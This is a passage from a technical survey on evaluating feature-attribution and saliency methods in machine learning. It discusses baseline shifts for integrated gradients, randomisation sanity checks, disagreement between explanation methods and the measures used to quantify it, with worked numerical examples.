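They trained the same four-layer network with strong, weak and no limits on L. The stronger the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. This shows that these methods' explanations can vary less between nearby inputs when the model is smooth. It doesn't show that nearby inputs have the same correct explanation, because they measured similarity only by input distance.

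### The constant-shift dispute

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tried to hold the model's reasoning fixed exactly. They took a network that reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and subtracted 1 from every pixel. They then changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift and a unit has weights w and bias b, the new bias is b − w · m, so

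w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b.

Every later step of the calculation is therefore unchanged. The linear function f₁(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ shows what happens to the attributions. Its output is 2 for the input (0.5, 1). After a shift of −1, the input is (−0.5, 0), and the compensated function f₂(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 also gives 2.

| Method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
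| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) both times | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved to (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The digit networks behaved the same way. The gradient passed the test, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moved with the shift. When the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients with the black baseline failed too. They also chose a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

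Schuster and Boge count this as a violation of EMR-1, assuming the distance between cases ignores the overall shift in pixel values.

The reply is that the baseline should have shifted too. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so a fixed zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) objects that comparing a black baseline that shifts with a zero baseline that doesn't "lacks fairness". When he shifted the zero baseline by the same constant, he got the original explanation back.

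Sundararajan and Najmi express the underlying principle as an axiom, affine scale invariance. A model that uses temperature should give the same attributions in Celsius and Fahrenheit, provided that one converts the input, the baseline and the model together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that a family of methods that includes the one behind integrated gradients satisfies it. For a shift, the proof takes one line. Since f₂(z) = f₁(z − m), integrated gradients for f₂ at x + m with baseline x′ + m equals

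(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the original attribution. This holds for any m, including the checkered pattern and the cat. Tan nevertheless reports that moving the baseline did not restore the explanation after a cross-shaped shift. With exact compensation that is impossible, so the biases in his network may not have cancelled the shift completely.

The reply works for integrated gradients but not for gradient times input, which has no separate baseline to move. It also assumes someone knows about the shift. A user who changes how the pixels are encoded and leaves the software's baseline at zero will get a different explanation without warning. In that case the formula is sound, but the user has applied it incorrectly.

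Calling the two cases similar also requires an assumption. The shifted image goes to a different network, and the two networks could give different outputs if both received the same unshifted image. The cases match only if each network receives the image in its own encoding, and anyone who can arrange that can also convert the baseline.

Moving the baseline keeps an explanation consistent but doesn't show that the original baseline was a good one. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) found no general solution in earlier work. They propose choosing a baseline on the model's decision boundary, where the model favours no class, and tested this on synthetic data. This boundary moves with the shift automatically. But their procedure selects a separate baseline for each input, so two neighbouring inputs could get different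 explanations only because their baselines differ.

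## Whether explanations change when the model or the prediction changes

Stability tests check that an explanation stays the same after a small change, while discrimination tests check that it changes after a large change to the model or the prediction. EMR-2, the counterpart of discriminant validity in psychology, requires the latter.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network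 does no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

The experiments used a large ImageNet network and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The methods tested included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

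| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost unchanged | Fails |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Same outline, different signs | Depends on the measure |

Schuster and Boge cite this experiment as showing that most saliency maps violate the global EMR-2, but only two methods clearly failed.

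The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 0.5, 1), and suppose the gradient is (2, −1, 3, 1) in the trained network and (−1, 2, −2, −3) in the random one. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1.5, 1) and (0, 0, −1, −3). Both maps leave the black pixels at zero and mark the other two, so a person sees the same shape. The Spearman correlation between the maps is 0.78 if the signs are ignored and −0.78 if they are kept. In the experiments on real networks, the correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the maps still looked like the original picture. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They also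 found that conclusions about images do not directly apply to text.

The maps from guided backpropagation resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues showed how a network's architecture can produce this effect. In a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLU units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

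### What the test depends on

A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, in which case a correct map highlights the digit for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined an object from one group of ImageNet classes with an object from another, and the correct label was always that of the object from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, the untrained network's map covered both, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

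Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so guided backpropagation does not ignore the model altogether. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and a method that reveals the difference only on specially built images may still be little help on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed.

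The choice of similarity measure matters too. On the ImageNet network, Grad-CAM passed by Adebayo and colleagues' overall verdict, but by structural similarity (SSIM) its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it equals

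(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a method ignores the network and fills its maps with fresh random numbers, the covariance is about zero. For numbers between 0 and 1 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009, the second factor is then about 0.005. The maps look completely different before and after randomisation, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score. Such a method satisfies EMR-2 easily but fails EMR-1, and running it twice on the unchanged network would expose it.

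Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures one after another and measured how the model's score changed. Guided backpropagation found regions that mattered more to the score than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although it did worse than all three under randomisation. This conflict may arise because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise. Blurred pictures are unusual inputs, however, so the blurring test does not prove that guided backpropagation is more faithful.

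Their other objection concerns the order of randomisation. If the network is written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones, randomising from the top changes g first and leaves φ intact. If φ does not depend on a feature, then g(φ(x)) does not depend on it either, whatever g is. A faithful attribution gives that feature a value near zero both before and after g is randomised, so the two maps should stay partly similar.

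Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights feed both into the next unit. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 6% chance of exceeding it. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually dominate the output even when g is random.

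In some networks, randomising a layer hardly changes the function. ResNets, for example, have skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the maps barely changed. EMR-2 does not require a new explanation here, because D, the difference between the models, is small. A better test would report D at each step. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) shows that this is practical, since it measures how far a network's output probabilities move when one layer is randomised. The size of this movement correlated with the loss of accuracy.

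Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects an explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) instead proposes two new versions to fix the test. The Smooth version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The Efficient version, already outlined by Hedström and colleagues in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), randomises the whole network and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex. This avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel and leaves no lower layers intact. It should also fail methods that produce a constant map or pure noise, since neither becomes more complex. But it could wrongly fail a method whose map moves to a different part of the image and keeps the same complexity.

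Researchers still use the original test, mostly to check a single new method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs it from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up and on single layers, which addresses the objection about order. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports two similarity measures, and the maps are more similar on one than on the other. *LAYER* (2025), a study of tissue layers in low back pain, relies on a drop in the average size of the attributions after randomisation. This is weaker evidence, because halving every attribution would also lower the average without changing the pattern.

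### Two predictions with the same map

Explanations can also fail to distinguish between different predictions of the same network. Schuster and Boge cite an example from Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. In her example, two radically different predictions have almost the same saliency map. Schuster and Boge count this as a violation of the local EMR-2.

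Both maps could still be correct. A heatmap shows where the network found evidence but not what it found there, and the same part of a picture can count towards two classes. Suppose a network gives class A a score of 10, with attributions (5, 4, 1), and class B a score of 9, with attributions (5, 3, 1). When each map is scaled to sum to 1, the two differ by only 0.13 in total. Subtracting B's unscaled attributions from A's gives (0, 1, 0), so A's lead comes entirely from the second feature. The separate maps explain each score correctly, but they don't show why the network chose A over B.

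Removing signs can make the maps for two classes identical. If the classes' scores are exact opposites, their gradients are too, so the absolute values are the same. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) addresses a related problem by comparing the gradients of all the class scores, not just the chosen one, and setting features identified as irrelevant to zero. With this change, two existing methods, including gradient times input, passed the randomisation tests.

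### Whether explanations change for the same reasons as predictions

EMR-2 measures only whether the explanation changes, while *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) measures whether it changes in response to the same things as the prediction. The procedure divides an image into regions and hides random subsets of them thousands of times. It then estimates how much hiding each region affects the model's confidence and how much it affects the explanation. Sensitivity consistency is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of estimates, so a random explanation should score about zero. A second version hides groups of the network's weights instead of image regions.

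An explanation method's score on one network is a poor guide to its score on another. When Tan hid image regions, almost every method scored above 0.6 on handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 0.609 on the digits but −0.012 on CIFAR10, where Grad-CAM scored only 0.052 and DeepLIFT was best with 0.351. On ImageNet pictures with a vision transformer, however, DeepLIFT did poorly, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did well.

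The results of the version that hides weights also differ from those of the randomisation test. On the digit network, guided backpropagation had one of the two highest scores, 0.29, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Both results can be true, because small changes to a map can follow the network's important weights while the map as a whole still looks like the input. But 0.29 is a low correlation, and Tan acknowledges that hiding weights or image regions creates networks and images unlike the originals.

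Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of the ImageNet predictions, and the explanations they preferred tended to score well on the measure. This supports a link between the measure and plausibility, but a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

### A correct explanation that never changes

The linear function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (3, 1) at every input. Its output is 20 at (10, −10) and −20 at (−10, 10), so a classifier that outputs the sign of f gives the two inputs opposite labels. The gradient still describes both correctly, because x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ everywhere. It fails the strict EMR-2, however, which requires different explanations for such distant cases.

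The probabilistic version, EMR-2′, does not help here, because it only allows a proportion of distant pairs below λ to share an explanation, and here all of them do. It rejects the correct gradient and a constant map for the same reason, so it cannot distinguish them.

The relaxation does help when shared explanations are less common. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are on. Suppose the data fall evenly into ten such regions with clearly different gradients, and distant inputs share a region no more often than chance. About 10% of distant pairs then have the same gradient, which violates the strict EMR-2 but satisfies EMR-2′ at λ = 0.2. With two regions the proportion would be 50%, and the same correct method would fail EMR-2′ too. The result depends on how close to linear the model is, so a test with a fixed λ partly measures the model.

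Raising λ only for pairs that should share an explanation does not solve the problem either. For the linear function, this exempts every pair and leaves nothing to test. The evaluator must also know beforehand that the shared explanation is right, but robustness was being tested because evaluators lack that knowledge.

Sensitivity consistency has the same problem. Hiding a feature changes the linear function's output but never its gradient, so there is nothing to correlate apart from chance variation.

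Gradient times input passes the local test, giving (30, −10) at the first input and (−30, 10) at the second. This does not make it more accurate than the gradient, because it measures something different, which is how much each feature contributed to this output. The global EMR-2 is a fairer test for the gradient because it compares models. When the model changes to x₁ + 3x₂, the gradient changes to (1, 3), while the constant map stays at (3, 1). The result still depends on whether the gradient is scaled. Doubling the original function to 6x₁ + 2x₂ changes almost every output, but the gradient scaled to sum to 1 remains (0.75, 0.25).

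### Models that agree on labels

Global EMR-1 requires the opposite, that similar models get similar explanations. Many accurate models can fit the same data, so it matters whether the choice among them changes the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP attributions for models, including trees, linear models and neural networks, that made the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two attributions was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same kind, but agreed much less between trees and linear models.

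Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, but whose explanation depends on which model the court uses. The explanation for XGBoost gives the most credit to prior convictions (38%), while the explanation for logistic regression, a linear model, gives the most to age (42%).

Interactions between features may explain the difference between model types. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), its weight times its distance from the average, so other features have no effect on it. A tree can learn that the effect of education on the prediction depends on experience, and its SHAP values then include that interaction.

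Thackshanaramana concludes that equivalent predictions do not imply equivalent explanations. Predictions are "equivalent" here when two models output the same label, 0 or 1, but the formula above divides up the score that determines the label. Suppose both features are 0 or 1 and a model outputs label 1 when its score exceeds 0.5. The scores 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ give the same label for all four possible inputs. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), their Shapley values are (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4), so the ranking reverses. Both models are linear, so the ranking can reverse even between models of the same kind and without an interaction between features.

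This also limits the paper's theorem that the gap between same-type and cross-type agreement persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. In one step of the proof, two trees that agree on more and more data end up with the same attributions, because SHAP values depend only on a model's input–output function and the distribution of the data. If that function's output were the label, the same argument would apply to a tree and a linear model that agreed on more and more data, and the gap would vanish. The persistent gap must therefore come from differences in the scores.

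The control experiment is also weak evidence of how much explanations differ between distinct models of the same type. When Thackshanaramana trained models of one type on identical data, their attributions correlated at 1.000 with no variation, which suggests that the paired models were nearly the same function. The main figure still matters in practice, because an auditor who checks only that two models make the same decisions will often miss a difference in their explanations.

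### Before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared explanations from earlier and later versions of the same networks. They adapted three networks trained on ImageNet to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data, then fine-tuned all the layers. The explanations came from passes 8 and 19 and covered only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

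The explanations come from two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each whole map a single weight computed from higher-order gradients. Overlap is the area marked in both explanations divided by the area marked in either, after a cut-off at 0.2 of the map's range. Correlation compares the full maps without a cut-off.

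| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM when stability is measured by overlap, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They want researchers to report at least two methods and regulators to require that the method be specified for medical devices.

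Only the top two networks swap places, since ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM depends largely on how the averages are weighted. Rare classes get more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 53% of each average despite making up only 4.2% of the test images. Without that weighting, InceptionV3's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the paper's statistical appendix classes as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows to 0.127. The choice of method still matters, because switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowers InceptionV3's overlap far more than DenseNet201's.

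The choice of measure matters even more. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods by correlation, but the least stable by overlap. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation. This may be because broad maps overlap by chance. Two unrelated maps that each mark 90% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.82, which is higher than any value in the table.

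It is also unclear whether the explanations should have stayed the same. Between the two versions, InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Keeping only correctly classified images holds the label fixed, but the predicted probability and the features the model uses can still change. InceptionV3 may have learned to use different parts of the X-ray. If so, a method whose maps stayed the same would have missed a real change.

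### Outputs or internals

Whether these explanations should have matched depends on whether D compares the networks' outputs or their internals. One argument for comparing outputs is that a network's internals can be rewritten without changing its function, as in the earlier example of rescaled ReLU weights. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) shows that such rewriting can change measurements of internals. In one test, a procedure for counting the main components of a model's activations gave a different count after the rewriting in 1,141 of 1,200 contexts. If D used such a measurement, EMR-2 could require different explanations for two versions of the same function. A loan applicant has no use for two explanations if both versions would give the same decision and score for any application.

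However, an output-based D can miss real differences, as with the earlier horse and watermark networks. Even networks that give the same output for every possible input can compute it differently. For example, one might multiply two binary inputs while another looks up the answer in a table. An engineer who wants to edit the network needs to know which of these it does. The distinction matters most for methods that describe features inside a network.

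A reasonable compromise is to compute D from whatever the explanation method uses. Grad-CAM uses a convolutional layer, so comparing outputs alone isn't enough to decide whether two Grad-CAM maps should match. Shapley values use only the model's outputs, both for the original input and for versions with features removed. Each step in the Shapley calculation subtracts one of these scores from another. If two models' scores differ by at most ε on all these versions, each step differs by at most 2ε between the models, and so does the average over all steps. With this D, global EMR-1 holds automatically for exact Shapley values, and two models with identical scores on all these versions must get identical attributions.

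The guarantee limits how much the attributions can change, but their order can still change. The scores 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ differ by at most 0.1 on the four inputs, and their Shapley values at (1, 1) differ by 0.1 per feature, within the limit of 0.2. But the two explanations rank the features in opposite order, so they disagree completely by rank correlation, the measure used in Thackshanaramana's study.

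## Agreement and disagreement between methods

Different methods can produce conflicting attributions for the same network and input. ER-1 requires methods with the same goal to agree within a tolerance, measured as the distance between their attributions. People who use explanations at work tend to measure agreement differently.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so the figures describe specialists rather than all users.

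All but one of the 25 participants said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. Four use the k features with the largest absolute attributions, and the other two use any set of features the user chooses.

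Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| | Salary | Debt | Age | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Method B | −6 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

With k = 3, and all four features in the last two rows, the measures give these scores.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-k overlap, the share of the top k features found in both lists | 1 |
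| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.83 |

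The same two explanations therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. By that rule, the explanations in the example disagree non-trivially on three of the six measures.

A single threshold of 0.75 is much stricter for some measures than for others. One of the study's datasets has seven features, and the main comparison on it uses k = 5. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, and never less than 60%, but their average rank agreement is only 14%. A feature agreement of 0.75 is therefore barely better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.75 is strong evidence that the rankings are related.

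### Disagreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression. They used four datasets and six models, from logistic regression to a convolutional network. Two datasets were tables, one on criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one on German loan applicants. The third contained news sentences, and the fourth contained photographs.

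For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. This is expected from their formulas, because the first pair computes slopes and the second computes contributions.

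The methods disagreed more on the news sentences. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. The gradient and gradient times input methods still shared 61% of their top words.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001. The first pair ranked image regions and the second ranked single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may affect agreement. That is plausible, but the two pairs also use different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the network's outputs for images with some regions switched off, so their rankings are likely to be similar. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad compute different quantities from each other. Summing the pixel attributions within each region and comparing the totals would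 separate the effect of feature size from the effect of the method.

In a second study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that they favored a method's theory or publication date (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%) and that they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflicts, and only 14% proposed measuring something like fidelity.

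### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have judged explanation methods by how well they agree with other methods. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each word, are poor explanations partly because they correlate weakly with other methods. Later papers presented a higher correlation as an improvement. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the established methods agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard.

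They trained two kinds of text model, an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They used LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP methods to explain 500 examples from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With no ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1.

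| Model | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.43 | 71% |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 55% |

Random rankings would put 50% of pairs in the same order. These averages exclude attention weights and comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, which would be similar by construction. Agreement between the same two methods also depended heavily on the model. On short film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the LSTM but only 0.05 for DistilBERT.

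Neely and colleagues object to grading the methods by agreement, but they don't conclude that the methods are bad. Grading by agreement assumes one ideal ranking, when many rankings may be equally faithful. For example, a few strongly positive or negative words may decide a film review's label, and there may be no right order for the rest. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which of the two matters more.

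For example, suppose a review has 20 words and only two of them affect the prediction. Both methods rank these two words first and second, and each puts the other 18 in random order. Of the 190 word pairs, 37 include at least one of these two words, and the methods agree on all 37. On the other 153 pairs, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 37/190, or 0.19. This is only slightly above DistilBERT's average, even though the methods agree perfectly on the words that matter. Feature agreement with k = 2 would give them a score of 1.

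Low correlation between two full rankings is therefore weak evidence that the methods disagree in a way that matters. Neely and colleagues recommend using tests with a known correct ranking or direct diagnostic tests instead. They also argue that high agreement does not prove quality, because without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

### Five choices behind an attribution

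Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that the designer or user of a method makes, often without stating them.

| Choice | What it decides | Examples of methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model's output is when only some features are present | SHAP and its variants |
| Baseline | Which input the case is compared with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
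| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the model receives | LIME, occlusion |
| Propagation rule | How credit passes backwards through the layers | DeepLIFT, LRP |

The earlier function x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂ shows how the path alone can change the attributions. Integrated gradients gave (3, 4.5) along a straight line from the baseline. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives (0, 7.5), and the reverse path gives (6, 1.5). These two paths match the two orders that the Shapley calculation averaged.

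Different procedures can also produce the same numbers. One common version of LRP gives exactly gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, the gradient stays constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives the same result. The three methods would agree perfectly on that network because of its architecture.

### Interactions and correlated features

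*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) examines two causes of disagreement between methods that compare a model's output with and without some of its features. The methods differ in how they credit interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and in how they fill in missing features when features are correlated.

Their example is the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄.

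The feature x₁ follows a normal distribution around 0, while x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature x₄ is x₃ plus normal noise, so those two are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1. There are three ways to credit x₁:

- The pure effect is the change in the expected output when x₁ is the only known feature. It is 0, because x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the two cases cancel out.
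- The full effect is the change when x₁ becomes known after everything else. It is 3, the whole interaction.
- The Shapley value is 1.5, because it splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂.

All three numbers are correct for their own definition. If two methods fill in missing features in the same way, Herbinger and colleagues prove that their attributions for feature i differ by

Σ w(S) · Δ(S), summed over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature.

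Here Δ(S) is the part of the output that the features in S produce only in combination, and w(S) is a weight that depends on the two methods. For the full effect and the Shapley value of x₁, the weight is 1/2 and the interaction is 3, so the difference is 1.5. If a model has no interactions, such methods give the same attributions.

The second cause appears in the credit for x₄. A marginal method fills in missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones, so when x₄ is 1, its pure effect is 2. A conditional method takes the known features into account. When x₄ is 1, x₃ is probably 1 as well, with an average of 0.76, so the pure effect of x₄ rises to 2.76. The marginal result reflects only how the formula uses x₄, while the conditional result also reflects the correlation between x₄ and x₃. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two local methods treat interactions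 alike, any disagreement between them comes entirely from this difference between marginal and conditional distributions.

The theorems don't explain every conflict between attributions, because Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as a difference due to one of these two choices. For example, the plain gradient doesn't remove any features, so the theorems don't explain why it differs from SHAP.

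Their GRANITE algorithm divides the data into regions where the chosen methods agree better. In the example, the interaction becomes 3x₁ in the region where x₂ = 1, and the pure and full effects of x₁ are identical there. On a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the algorithm separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so an average over all days describes neither pattern well. One split reduced the disagreement between pure and full effects to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 4%.

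The methods agree partly because each explanation covers only one region of the data. An explanation of rentals on working days does not show which features matter over the whole year. The algorithm also chooses its regions to reduce disagreement, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be if the regions had been fixed beforehand. The algorithm works best when effects change abruptly, because a smooth change may require too many regions for the result to be easy to read.

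### One method, five replacements

Disagreement can be just as strong between two settings of one method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied a form of occlusion to a network that marks water in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area marked as water. This drop was the patch's score, which was positive if the patch had supported the prediction and negative if it had counted against it.

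They tried five replacements, each of which represents a different idea of an absent patch.

| Replacement | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Mostly positive scores, higher for land than for water |
| Average land value | Water supports the prediction in some images and counts against it in others |
| Random constant based on the surroundings | Similar to the average land value, with more local variation |
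| Patch from another image | Similar to the average land value, with a stronger contrast between land and water |
| The same pixels in random order | High scores along the edges of the water |

The first result is partly an artefact. Water looks dark on radar, so replacing a patch of land with the lowest value removes evidence about land but also inserts something that resembles water. The third and fourth replacements resemble the second because most of the dataset is land, so a random value or patch usually shows land as well. The agreement among these three is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

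Replacing the largest patches, which were 128 by 128 pixels and covered a sixteenth of the image, changed the prediction more than replacing patches of 8 by 8 pixels. But a large patch could cover a narrow river and both of its banks, and because each patch had only one score, it was impossible to tell which part had affected the prediction.

To check faithfulness, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted the highest-scoring areas first and measured how quickly the network stopped finding the water. With maps based on the lowest value, accuracy fell slowly at first, so those maps had not ranked the decisive evidence highest. Maps based on the average land value did much better on images with very little water, where accuracy collapsed within the first 10% of deletions, but they also missed the decisive evidence on several other groups of images. The test may favour these maps because it replaced deleted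 water with the image's average land value, almost the same replacement that had produced them.

### A protocol for investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same class score, and use the same features, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
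3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks reveal no mismatch that could explain it.

The comparison of integrated gradients with SmoothGrad on the earlier photographs stops at the protocol's second step because SmoothGrad has no baseline. KernelSHAP has no sampling error to measure at the third step on the COMPAS data because Krishna and colleagues evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features.

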